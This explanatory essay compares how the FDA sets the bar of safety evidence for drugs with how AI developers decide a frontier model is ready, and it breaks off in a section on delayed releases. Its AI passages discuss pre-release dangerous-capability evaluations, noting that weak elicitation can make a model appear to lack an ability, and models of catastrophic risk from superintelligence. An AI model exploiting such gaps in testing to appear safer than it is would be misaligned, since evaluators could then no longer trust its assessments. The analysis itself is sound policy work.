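# Pressure to accept thin safety evidence, in drug approval and in AI

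## How drug regulators and AI developers decide that evidence is enough

Before a new medicine or AI model reaches the public, someone has to decide whether there is enough evidence that it is safe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency that can keep a drug off the market, decides this for medicines sold in the United States. For AI models, it is mostly the company that built the model that decides. The evidence bar is the amount of proof of safety or benefit that the decision-maker requires before allowing a product's release. Evidence is thin when it is limited, indirect, or too weak to rule out the harm in question.

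Drug regulators and AI developers both face pressure to accept thinner evidence. Patients with serious diseases and no other treatment have persuaded the FDA to approve some drugs on less proof than it normally wants. AI developers and governments now face similar demands from rival companies, users, and people who fear losing a race with China. But the ordinary standard of evidence, which is the first thing to compare, differs greatly between the two fields.

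### The FDA's ordinary standard

A 1938 law required American manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it, but they could start selling it if the FDA did not act within 60 days. They did not have to show that the drug worked.

Thalidomide changed this. The sedative, which pregnant women in Europe, Canada and elsewhere took for morning sickness, left children with missing or shortened limbs. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide. In the United States, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve the drug because the safety data were insufficient and more anecdotal than clinical. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the company seeking approval had meanwhile sent the drug to 1,200 physicians, and 17 deformed infants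 were then born in the United States.

Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in October 1962. Their best-known provision added a requirement to prove that a drug works, although Kelsey had been able to hold thalidomide back on safety grounds under the old law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices and extravagant advertising since 1959, and the public furor over thalidomide led Congress to pass a strengthened version of his bill. From then on, the FDA also had to approve a drug before anyone could market it.

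Current law puts the burden of proof on a drug's maker, so a gap in the evidence counts against the drug. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, if they "do not show that such drug is safe", or if the agency has too little information to tell. It must also refuse if there is no "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effect its maker claims.

*Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), an FDA draft guidance for drug companies, explains that all drugs have adverse effects, so "safe" means that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks in the intended use. A riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit.

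Evidence for a new drug comes from trials run in stages. Researchers first give the drug to healthy volunteers to check that it is safe. According to the Florida Department of Health, the next stage usually has hundreds of participants and the last has thousands. In the strongest designs, researchers randomly assign participants to receive either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment, and neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which. Without such a comparison group, researchers can't distinguish the drug's effect from improvement that would have happened anyway, or from bias introduced by the hopes of those measuring the results.

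A drug with no effect can still pass a trial by chance. Under the usual statistical test, this happens about one time in forty (a one-sided significance level of 0.025). If the FDA asks for two independent trials, an ineffective drug passes both about once in 1,600 attempts. How much this risk matters depends on how many of the drugs being tested work, as the FDA also points out. Suppose that 100 drugs enter a final trial, that only 10 of them work, and that the trial detects nine in ten working drugs. Nine working drugs pass, along with about two ineffective ones, so roughly one in five of the drugs that pass is ineffective. If 50 of the 100 work, that share falls below one in thirty. Requiring a second trial when only 10 work would reduce the share to under one in a hundred, but would also reject about one more working drug.

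For decades the FDA's default was to require two trials. A 1997 change in the law allowed it to accept one, together with "confirmatory evidence" such as results from a related disease or from similar drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed all novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, approvals were most often based on one study. BioPharma Dive reported that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, a top deputy, had announced in a medical journal that one pivotal trial would generally be enough. In its June 2026 draft guidance, the FDA gives companies more detail on the one-trial route but warns that a single trial meeting the usual statistical threshold may not be enough for a drug that was unlikely to work in the first place.

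This may not last. The guidance is still a draft, and a later acting head of the agency has retreated from policies that Makary issued in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*.

### Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

Trials are slow partly because the outcomes that patients care about take a long time to appear. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of such an outcome. The FDA gives blood pressure as an example. Trials of many different drugs have shown that lowering it reduces the risk of stroke, so a company can now test a new drug by measuring blood pressure in a smaller group, without waiting for strokes.

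That surrogate has a long record, and the FDA classes such measures as validated. Other surrogates rest on a plausible mechanism and limited clinical data, and can fail badly. The National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Accelerated Approval Process for New Pharmaceuticals* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, describes a well-known failure in which drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, as intended, but increased deaths.

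Accelerated approval is the route that lets a drug onto the market on a surrogate of this less certain kind. The FDA created it by regulation in 1992, after the experience of the AIDS epidemic, and Congress later wrote it into statute. The legal test, in the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, has three parts:

1. The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition.
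2. It must affect a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", or a clinical outcome that shows up earlier than death or irreversible harm and is reasonably likely to predict it.
3. The FDA must take into account how severe, rare or common the condition is, and "the availability or lack of alternative treatments". A serious condition with no adequate treatment is what regulators call an unmet need.

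In return, the FDA may require a confirmatory trial, a study after approval to confirm that the drug helps patients. It may require the trial to be under way before approval, and it can use a faster procedure to withdraw the drug if the company delays the trial or the trial fails.

The accelerated approval statute expressly leaves the "substantial evidence" standard in place. The company still needs solid, controlled evidence that its drug changes the surrogate. The evidence can be thinner for the link between the surrogate and the patient's health, which the company can leave unsettled. For that link, the law accepts evidence from outside controlled trials, such as epidemiology or the biology of the disease. Peter Stein, an FDA official, said at the National Academies workshop that the agency therefore has to be comfortable with a failure rate. The FDA granted about 300 accelerated approvals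 between 1992 and 2021.

Regulators also accept surrogates outside this route. Most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals for expanded uses that relied on surrogates, according to a study described in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*.

### Who decides that an AI model is ready

No agency has a general power to refuse the release of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), as the FDA can refuse a drug. The developer decides, usually under its own published safety framework. The framework sets out which test results call for which safeguards, or for a delay. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023 and compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen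 companies promised to publish a framework, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

In most of the frameworks, the developer names in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous, most often help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automating AI research. It then runs pre-release evaluations, which test the model's dangerous abilities, its behaviour and its safeguards. The developer commits to stronger protection against theft and misuse if the model comes near a threshold. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

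Biological risk is a fair example of what AI safety tests measure. When Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it looked at how much the model helped novices in trials, how well it could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how it scored on a public set of biology questions. The FDA would call these measures surrogates, because they stand in for the harm itself. Nobody could run a trial in which the outcome was an attack. These surrogates also lack the backing that blood pressure has, because there is no long series of past cases in which evaluators could compare test scores with what happened later.

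A drug company runs trials to show that its drug has a benefit, whereas an AI developer mostly runs evaluations to show that its model lacks a given ability. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to elicit it. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks addressed this by committing the developer to elicit the model's full capabilities. If testers do not try hard, the weak test makes a model easier to release, while a weak drug trial is grounds for refusing approval.

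The burden of proof shifts once a model crosses a threshold, because the developer must then be satisfied that its safeguards are good enough. But the developer makes that judgment itself, and all twelve frameworks include provisions for revising them.

Outsiders have some influence but little power to block a release. In their frameworks, companies describe oversight by boards or third parties largely as something they intend to explore. Without a law or contract that guarantees access, an outside evaluator sees only as much of a model as the developer chooses to show. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but they still define the thresholds themselves. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.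 Neither the law nor the code requires an official's approval before a release. US federal agencies also test some models, mainly for national security risks.

In this respect, AI is closer to the drug market before 1962 than after, because a product is released unless somebody finds a reason to stop it.

### Two errors

Anyone who controls a release can make a false approval, which lets out a product that does harm or a drug that does nothing, or a false refusal, which holds back a product that would have helped. With a fixed amount of evidence, a stricter threshold reduces false approvals but increases false refusals, as the second trial did in the example of the 100 drugs. More evidence can reduce both, but collecting it takes time, during which everyone who would have benefited goes without.

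The victims of a false refusal are harder to see. Doctors could identify thalidomide's victims and trace their injuries to the drug. When a patient dies while a good drug is still in testing, the death certificate records the disease as the cause. Even after the drug has been shown to work, researchers can estimate how many people it would have saved but can rarely say which ones. Similarly, if an AI developer holds back for three months a model that would have helped doctors catch some missed diagnoses, the patients affected will never learn that it would have helped them. Officials and executives who fear blame therefore have a reason to prefer false refusals, which is a serious argument for pressure in the other direction.

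The argument is limited, though, because some victims of false approvals are just as invisible. People with heart disease die often enough that doctors would not find a few more deaths among those on a heart-rhythm drug strange. It took a comparison group to reveal the extra deaths. A patient who spends their last year on a useless drug also looks like any other patient who died of the disease. Thalidomide's harm was easy to recognise because the injury was so unusual, which does not mean that drug harms are generally easy to recognise.

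### Five ways a bar can fall

Demands for "flexibility" can mean quite different things. There are at least five ways to lower an evidence bar:

1. Less time for tests. A developer gives its testers one week with a new model where they used to have four.
2. A weaker measure. A regulator approves a heart drug because it steadies the heartbeat, without evidence that patients live longer.
3. Comparison with rivals in place of an absolute standard. A developer releases a model that gives some help with weapons because competitors' models already give as much.
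4. A shifted burden of proof. Before 1962 a company could sell a drug because the FDA had not objected within 60 days.
5. Evidence postponed until after release. A company sells a drug under accelerated approval while its confirmatory trial is still enrolling patients.

Comparison with rivals needs the most care because it sounds so reasonable. In AI it is usually called marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what rivals' products already pose, rather than its total risk. The estimate depends on the baseline. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR reviewed, compared the help a model gives would-be makers of biological weapons with the help available from 2021 tools. The same model would seem to add far less if compared with the best rival model of the day.

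In a non-inferiority trial, a company tries to show that its drug is not much worse than an existing one. The FDA finds such trials credible when the older drug has already shown a large and consistent effect, because otherwise the two drugs could perform similarly because neither works. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's claim that its model is no more dangerous than competing models is reassuring only if somebody has established that those models are safe.

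The burden of proof can also shift without a change in the statute. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, interprets the one-trial draft to mean that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies once had to explain why they had run only one.

These changes often occur together. Accelerated approval, for example, relies on a weaker measure and postpones some of the evidence until after approval. The later study is supposed to make up for the weaker measure, but that depends on the company finishing it and the regulator acting if the result is bad.

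## The case for early access when patients have no other treatment

A person with a fatal disease and no treatment for it has little to lose from an unproven drug. If the drug is useless, the disease kills them as it would have anyway, but if it works and they can't get it in time, they die because of the wait. People who argue from unmet need conclude that a regulator who insists on the usual proof in such a case leaves patients exposed to a greater danger, going untreated, than the risk from the drug.

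AIDS patients and their friends pressed this argument on the FDA between 1987 and 1992, and accelerated approval came out of those years.

### From AZT to the 1992 rule

Zidovudine (AZT), the first drug against HIV, went from its first human tests to approval in two years, when the average was eight, according to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations* (1988). The evidence for it was good, because a controlled trial had shown a dramatic gain in survival among people with advanced AIDS. But AZT was often highly toxic. Some patients could not tolerate it, others got worse despite taking it, and neither group had another treatment.

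The FDA had a procedure for giving unapproved drugs to desperately ill people, and it issued new rules for it in 1987. Activists found the rules nearly useless. They complained that the standard of proof was almost as high as for full approval, according to *Unproven AIDS Therapies* (Levi, 1991), a history based mainly on interviews with the participants.

The best-known protest came from ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, founded in New York in 1987. On 11 October 1988, about 1,500 people gathered outside the FDA's headquarters, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. They wanted faster drug research and approval. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) records a chant that began "Fifty-two will die today". Police arrested nearly 175 people.

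Ten days later the FDA issued an interim rule that allowed it to approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after the second of the usual three stages of trials. The protest may not have prompted the rule, because Vice President George Bush, who chaired a task force on reducing regulation, had already asked the agency for such procedures on 3 August. The activists had allies who wanted lighter regulation for their own reasons. Levi counts drug companies and the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, among them.

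ACT UP's more original contribution was a proposal called parallel track. From the start of second-stage trials, a company would also supply its drug to people who could not join those trials and had no reasonable alternative. The group's Treatment and Data Committee presented the idea in April 1988 to officials and researchers at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the lead federal institute for AIDS research. Its director, Anthony Fauci, at first took the usual scientific view that early access would draw patients away from the trials. Activists persuaded him that the trials would lose nobody if only people who could not join them were eligible. He endorsed parallel track in a speech in June 1989, without warning the FDA or his own superior.

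The test case was didanosine, or ddI, a drug from Bristol-Myers. The activists argued that anyone who wanted to take an informed risk should be able to get it. The company and the FDA wanted a narrower release. The two sides compromised on people with "no other options", then argued for weeks over what that meant. The scheme the government announced on 28 September 1989 covered patients who could not tolerate AZT or for whom it was not working, provided they could not get into a trial. Three trials, planned for 2,600 patients, were to run at the same time.

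The FDA approved ddI in 1991 and a similar drug, zalcitabine (ddC), in 1992. It based both approvals on a surrogate endpoint, the number of CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys) in the blood. The accelerated approval rule of December 1992 made this practice a standing procedure.

Early access drew objections from inside and outside the FDA. According to Pharma Intelligence's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent with FD&C Act*, Paul Leber, who ran the FDA division that would review Alzheimer's drugs, argued that early access to "promising" drugs differs from early access to safe and effective ones. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992) addressed another objection, that an unvalidated surrogate allowed "belief rather than evidence" to support a claim that a drug worked. The agency replied that only the link between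 the surrogate and patients' health could be left unproven, and that a company would need good grounds for believing in that link. For ddI, the AZT studies provided some grounds, with data on how changes in CD4 counts related to what happened to patients.

One commenter proposed that the FDA instead keep to outcomes that matter to patients but accept weaker statistical evidence, with a significance level of 0.15 or 0.20 in place of 0.05, and let companies reach the normal level after approval. The agency refused. It would accept uncertainty about what a laboratory result meant for patients, but not about whether the result was real.

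### What happened to the HIV drugs, and to the rule

The HIV approvals turned out well. In the European Delta trial, people starting treatment lived longer on AZT combined with ddI or ddC than on AZT alone. In 1996 the FDA gave accelerated approval to indinavir, one of the first protease inhibitors, based on CD4 counts and viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. The following year, the ACTG 320 trial reported results for 1,156 patients. Among those who took indinavir with two older drugs, 6 percent developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 percent of those who took the older drugs alone. The FDA later accepted viral load as a basis for ordinary approval.

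CD4 counts were a less reliable surrogate. In the Concorde trial, reported in 1993, doctors gave AZT early to people who had HIV but no symptoms. Their CD4 counts improved, but they lived no longer than people whose treatment was deferred. So even in HIV treatment, where accelerated approval did best, a surrogate that was useful at one stage of the disease was misleading at another.

Congress wrote accelerated approval into law in 1997 and widened it in 2012. Diu (2022), in *Slowing Down Accelerated Approval*, describes how lawmakers encouraged the FDA to use it beyond the HIV and cancer drugs it began with. The 2012 law encouraged its use for rare diseases in particular, and with a broad range of surrogate endpoints. That same year, President Obama's science advisers named Alzheimer's disease, muscular dystrophy and spinal muscular atrophy as possible candidates.

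These diseases fit the unmet-need argument as well as AIDS did, but the evidence for their surrogates was weaker. HIV researchers could check CD4 counts against the results of a drug that had already extended lives. In 2012 no drug had ever slowed Alzheimer's disease, so researchers had no successful treatment that could show which laboratory measurement predicted a benefit. The FDA had warned in 1992 that "great care is needed" if no experience links a surrogate to a clinical success.

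### Four premises

The unmet-need argument rests on four claims. Patients die while they wait for a drug to be approved. Those who take the drug early have agreed to the risk. The outcome of their disease is known, and it is so bad that almost any risk seems worth taking. If the drug proves harmful or ineffective, a trial will show it and the drug will be withdrawn. Any one of these claims can be false even if the others are true.

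Delaying any drug that works kills people. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market foundation, calls those who died waiting for good drugs an "invisible graveyard." But most drugs fail, so a delay kills fewer people than die during it. Of 174 new drugs that entered human testing in the United States between 1976 and 1978, 70 percent got through the first stage and 20 percent won approval, according to figures in the FDA's 1988 rule. A drug at the start of the second stage, when parallel track would release it, thus had about two chances in seven of winning approval. Suppose that each of the 52 people a day in the chant could have taken such a drug, and that it would have prevented a third of the deaths if it worked. The delay would then kill about five people a day on average. That is 1,800 a year, which is enough to justify a protest but only about a tenth of the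 figure in the chant.

The case for early access also depends on how long the delay lasts. In one study that Diu cites, the median drug in any of the FDA's expedited programmes reached approval 0.9 years sooner than the median drug outside them. Drugs in the programmes may differ from the rest in other ways, so this is only a rough estimate of the time saved.

AIDS activists disagreed about whether a patient's consent was enough to justify early access. Some took the essentially libertarian position that people with AIDS should be free to choose an experimental drug even if they were eligible for a trial of it. Neil Schram, who chaired the AIDS task force of a gay and lesbian physicians' group, thought people whom AZT had failed needed ddI because it was their only hope, but he would not extend access further. Even with a right to choose, he wrote in 1989, people "would not have sufficient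 information to make an intelligent choice among untested drugs". This seems right, and it limits how much consent can justify. Patients can knowingly accept nausea, nerve damage or an early death, but it is harder to say what they have accepted when nobody can tell them whether the drug has any effect.

The easiest premise to grant is that these patients will do very badly without treatment, but it can support more testing as well as less. When nearly everyone with a disease dies of it within a year or two, a drug that saves lives will show its effect quickly, as AZT did. The FDA used this reasoning to turn down the proposal for weaker statistics, since trials have to be long and large only when a drug's effect is small or hard to detect. The hard cases are terrible diseases in which patients decline over many years, because a short trial can't show much.

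The argument for accepting thin evidence is strongest for the first effective drug and weakens with each one that follows. By 2010, a person with HIV in the United States had a choice of good treatments, so a new HIV drug had to compete with those.

The commitments to keep testing ddI and ddC after approval were about as strong as such commitments get. When the FDA approved the drugs, the studies of whether they benefited patients were nearly complete. A federal institute was overseeing the studies, so they did not depend on the makers' willingness to finish them, and both makers had agreed in advance to withdraw the drugs quickly if they failed. Under the 1992 rule, confirmatory trials were likewise supposed to be under way, usually, by the time of approval, though companies have not always finished theirs.

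### How likely does a drug have to be to work?

Suppose 10,000 people a year develop a fatal disease. A new drug will save 1,000 of them each year if it works, but its side effects will kill 100 of them each year if it doesn't. A proper trial would take two years.

Releasing a useless drug now costs 200 lives before the trial exposes it. Holding back a good drug for the same two years costs 2,000. If *p* is the chance that the drug works, early release costs fewer lives on average when

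*p* × 2,000 > (1 − *p*) × 200

that is, when *p* is more than 200 in 2,200, or about 9 percent. In general the threshold is U / (U + D), where U is the loss from releasing a useless drug and D is the loss from delaying a good one. A drug with two chances in seven, or 29 percent, clears it easily. Waiting would cost 571 lives on average and releasing the drug 143.

If the disease were milder, so that a working drug would save only 20 lives a year with the same side effects, the threshold would rise to 83 percent. Hardly any drug would meet that without a full trial.

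The answer also depends heavily on when the promised trial finishes. If it takes eight years instead of two once the drug is on sale, a useless drug kills 800 people before anyone finds out, and the threshold rises from 9 percent to 29 percent. The drug that easily passed the old threshold now only breaks even, although patients are just as willing to take it and the disease is as deadly as before. If the trial never finishes, the losses continue indefinitely.

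### The Bayesian analysis

The calculation above compares releasing a drug now with testing it first. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked how strict the test should be if a company does run a trial. The usual false-positive rate, the chance that an ineffective drug passes, is 2.5 percent whatever the disease. They looked for the rate that would do the least harm to patients with each disease.

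An earlier version of the paper sets out the method. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, imagined a trial that compares a drug with a placebo or the existing treatment in two groups of equal size. The drug either has a modest benefit or has none and causes side effects, and each possibility gets a 50 percent chance. They then put a price on each kind of mistake, in health rather than money:

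- The cost per patient of approving a useless drug is 0.07, an estimate of the average harm from the adverse effects of medical treatment in the United States.
- The cost per patient of rejecting a good drug is the severity of the disease, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. They calculated it from American figures for 2010, by adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it.
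- The trial has costs of its own. Participants may take a useless drug with side effects, and every extra participant delays a good drug a little for everybody else.

Trial statisticians measure the difference between the two groups in standard errors, a unit that reflects how much the difference would vary by chance. A drug passes if the difference is above a cut-off. If rejecting a good drug and approving a useless one were equally harmful, the best cut-off would be halfway between zero and the difference that a working drug should produce. The best cut-off is lower for more severe diseases. For pancreatic cancer, with a severity of 0.71, rejecting a good drug is about ten times as harmful as approving a useless one. A working drug should produce a difference of about 2.8 standard errors in the recommended trial, so the halfway point is 1.4. The tenfold difference in harm lowers the best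 cut-off to about 0.6, compared with the conventional 1.96.

These are some of the results for the 25 diseases in the 2015 version:

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
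| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

In the published version, Isakov and colleagues put the best approval threshold at 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. They conclude that the FDA's usual threshold is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and too lax for milder ones. Advocates of early access tend to quote only the finding about the deadliest diseases.

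The severity measure accounts for existing treatments, and on the 2010 figures the best false-positive rate for an HIV drug is almost exactly the conventional one. On this analysis, HIV, the disease that gave rise to accelerated approval, no longer qualifies for a special standard.

The results are sensitive to the assumed chance that a drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising this chance from 50 to 60 percent raises the best false-positive rate for pancreatic cancer from 27.9 to 51.2 percent, which would make a useless drug more likely to pass than to fail. If only one drug in ten works, their formula gives a rate of about 9 percent for a trial of the same size. Keeping the rate at 27.9 percent would then be a serious mistake, because out of 100 drugs, about 25 useless ones would pass along with the 10 good ones.

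The 50 percent figure is a convention based on the idea that nobody should enter a randomised trial unless doctors are unsure which treatment is better. Montazerhodjat and Lo themselves think that the FDA, which sees every company's data, could choose a better figure. The agency has since drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with what was known beforehand. *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) comments on that guidance.

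The analysis supports accelerated approval less than it appears to, for two reasons. First, the recommended trial is still large and randomised. For pancreatic cancer it has more than 2,000 patients, only about a quarter fewer than a conventional trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting the same effect. Second, the analysis deals only with errors due to chance. A false-positive rate of 28 percent means accepting a greater risk that a drug passed by chance, a concession the FDA refused to make in 1992. With a poor surrogate, the drug does change the measurement but the patient is no better off, and a larger trial of the same surrogate would only measure that change more precisely.

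### Objections and replies

One old worry is that early access gives patients false hope. At a 1989 hearing on parallel track, William Schultz, a lawyer with the consumer group Public Citizen, supported the idea but proposed testing it by asking whether the programme would let through laetrile, a sham cancer remedy. Schultz said that laetrile could presumably pass a safety check and that there was no evidence it worked. Even ddI fell short of some hopes. Early admirers expected "AZT without tears", but ddI had toxic effects of its own, which appeared only in longer trials.

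Advocates reply that adults with a fatal disease can tell hope from a guarantee, and that leaving them with no hope is hardly kinder. But in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, a veteran AIDS activist recalls that activists pushed for accelerated approval and then "quickly realized that access to drugs alone was insufficient to save our lives". They needed to know which drugs worked, so they learned trial design from biostatisticians and argued for better trials.

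Cost is a stronger objection to early approval than to early access. Under parallel track, companies were to supply drugs free, and patients risked mainly their own health. Approval shifts costs to insurers and taxpayers, who did not agree to bear them. Medicare gave the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which Diu reports was expected to cost $56,000 a year, as one reason for a premium rise of about 15 percent for 2022. Advocates can fairly answer that, in principle, price is a separate problem from evidence and an insurer could pay less until the confirmatory trial is finished. But in 1992 the FDA assured companies that drugs with accelerated approval would meet the legal standard and so be eligible for reimbursement like any others.

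Researchers worried most about recruitment. In July 1989, investigators told Fauci that people joined AIDS trials largely to get the drugs, and that fewer would enrol if they could get them elsewhere. One investigator feared that those who did enrol would no longer be typical patients. Recruiting for trials of other drugs could also be harder, because likely participants might already be taking ddI and not want to stop.

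Advocates replied that parallel track was only for people who could not join a trial. They could also point out that desperate people make poor trial subjects. Researchers already worried that patients were not following trial protocols, and patients who could get a drug another way would have less reason to enrol under false pretences. The experience with ddI partly supports the advocates, since its trials were nearly complete when the FDA approved it, two years after early release began.

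Approval makes a trial harder to run than parallel track did, because anyone with a prescription can then get the drug. Diu notes that patients ask why they should risk a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. Giving anyone a placebo also becomes harder to justify. A company can avoid much of this problem by enrolling its patients before approval.

The newest form of the unmet-need argument concerns who should set the standard of evidence. A former FDA patient liaison defended the aducanumab approval in *Critics Suggest FDA Approving Aduhelm Will Erode the “Public Trust”*, published in June 2021 on *FDA Law Blog*, which a law firm runs. The liaison argued that no set of data removes all doubt, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable, and people with the disease have the best claim to a say. People with cancer accept side effects that nobody would tolerate in a cold remedy.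 Similarly, people with a progressive disease may accept less certainty of benefit, because they would permanently lose abilities while waiting several years for another study. The liaison and the firm have an interest in the answer, since they help patient groups prepare for meetings with the FDA, but the argument still deserves to be considered on its merits.

The threshold of evidence for approving a drug depends on how bad it is to take a useless drug and how bad it is to miss a good one. Patients know more about both than any statistician does, and if they say that a lost year matters more to them than a course of side effects, the threshold should be lower. But their preferences don't change whether a particular drug works, so a patient who would accept a 20 percent chance still needs someone to find out whether the chance is 20 percent or 2 percent.

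Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that the FDA set up a board of patient representatives, perhaps joined by doctors, carers and companies, to quantify the harm from each kind of mistake. The agency would consider the board's estimates, but FDA officials alone would decide on each drug, so that no party could manipulate the process to get the answer it wanted.

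## The case that users should not be kept waiting for capable AI

Users who want AI developers to release models sooner, or to keep old ones available, make three arguments that resemble the patients' case for early access. The first is that AI will cure diseases, so delay costs lives. The second is that people who defend computer networks need the strongest models before attackers get them. The third is that adults who prefer a particular model, or have grown attached to it, should be able to choose it.

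### Lives lost to delay

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a personal reason to want AI soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, slowing AI by a year would mean that more people die, as his father did, shortly before a cure arrives. Amodei nonetheless goes on to call for slower development.

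The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), worked out how much risk this argument could justify. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might prevent most of those deaths.

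In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance *x* of failure, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

that is, when *x* is below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

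These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. A developer could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Each extra year of waiting costs the lives of those who die that year, but it reduces the chance of failure for everyone else. In Bostrom's next model, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

Here *p* is the chance of failure today, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ (1 in 40) before a successful launch and *m*₁ (1 in 1,400) after it. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

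Suppose that the chance of failure is 20 percent and that research cuts it by a tenth each year, so that *r* is about 0.105. The best delay is then about eight months. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
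| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make the most sense when safety research advances at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting is pointless unless the risk is extreme, and if it is very fast, there is soon no need to wait any longer.

The results depend heavily on the assumed death rate, though, and Bostrom's seems too high for this purpose. His rate of one person in 40 each year would mean about 200 million deaths annually, but 170,000 deaths a day add up to only 62 million. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are unlikely to die for decades. With the actual death rate of about 0.76 percent, the formula gives a delay of about 11 years in the example above, instead of eight months. The best delay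 would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate will rise as today's population ages, but still far longer than Bostrom's.

Bostrom's more detailed models also support testing more than the 97 percent figure suggests. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly, then be prepared to pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years. In one model, researchers test the system repeatedly, and a more dangerous system fails more often. The best policy is to launch soon if it keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. These imagined tests can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. Bostrom adds that their value depends on whether the people in charge let the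 results change their decision.

In the main scenario of the economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), competing companies run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, and slowing down by a month would reduce it by about two percentage points. About 5 million people, or 0.06 percent of the world's population, die in an average month. Even if AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a month's delay would save about thirty times as many lives on average as would be lost by waiting, provided the catastrophe would kill everyone. Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, and the catastrophe might not kill everyone. Under other assumptions in Gan's model, delay increases the danger because people are exposed for longer to AI models already in use.

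Both analyses concern AI near or above the level of the best human experts, so they are little help in deciding whether a company should release an ordinary new model this month or in the autumn. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of that level would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. A developer that holds a model back from the public for three months may therefore delay cures by much less than that, especially if it lets medical researchers use the model in the meantime.

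### Defenders first

Anthropic tried this kind of arrangement in software security. On 7 April 2026, it announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, reported on his blog that Anthropic said the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare.

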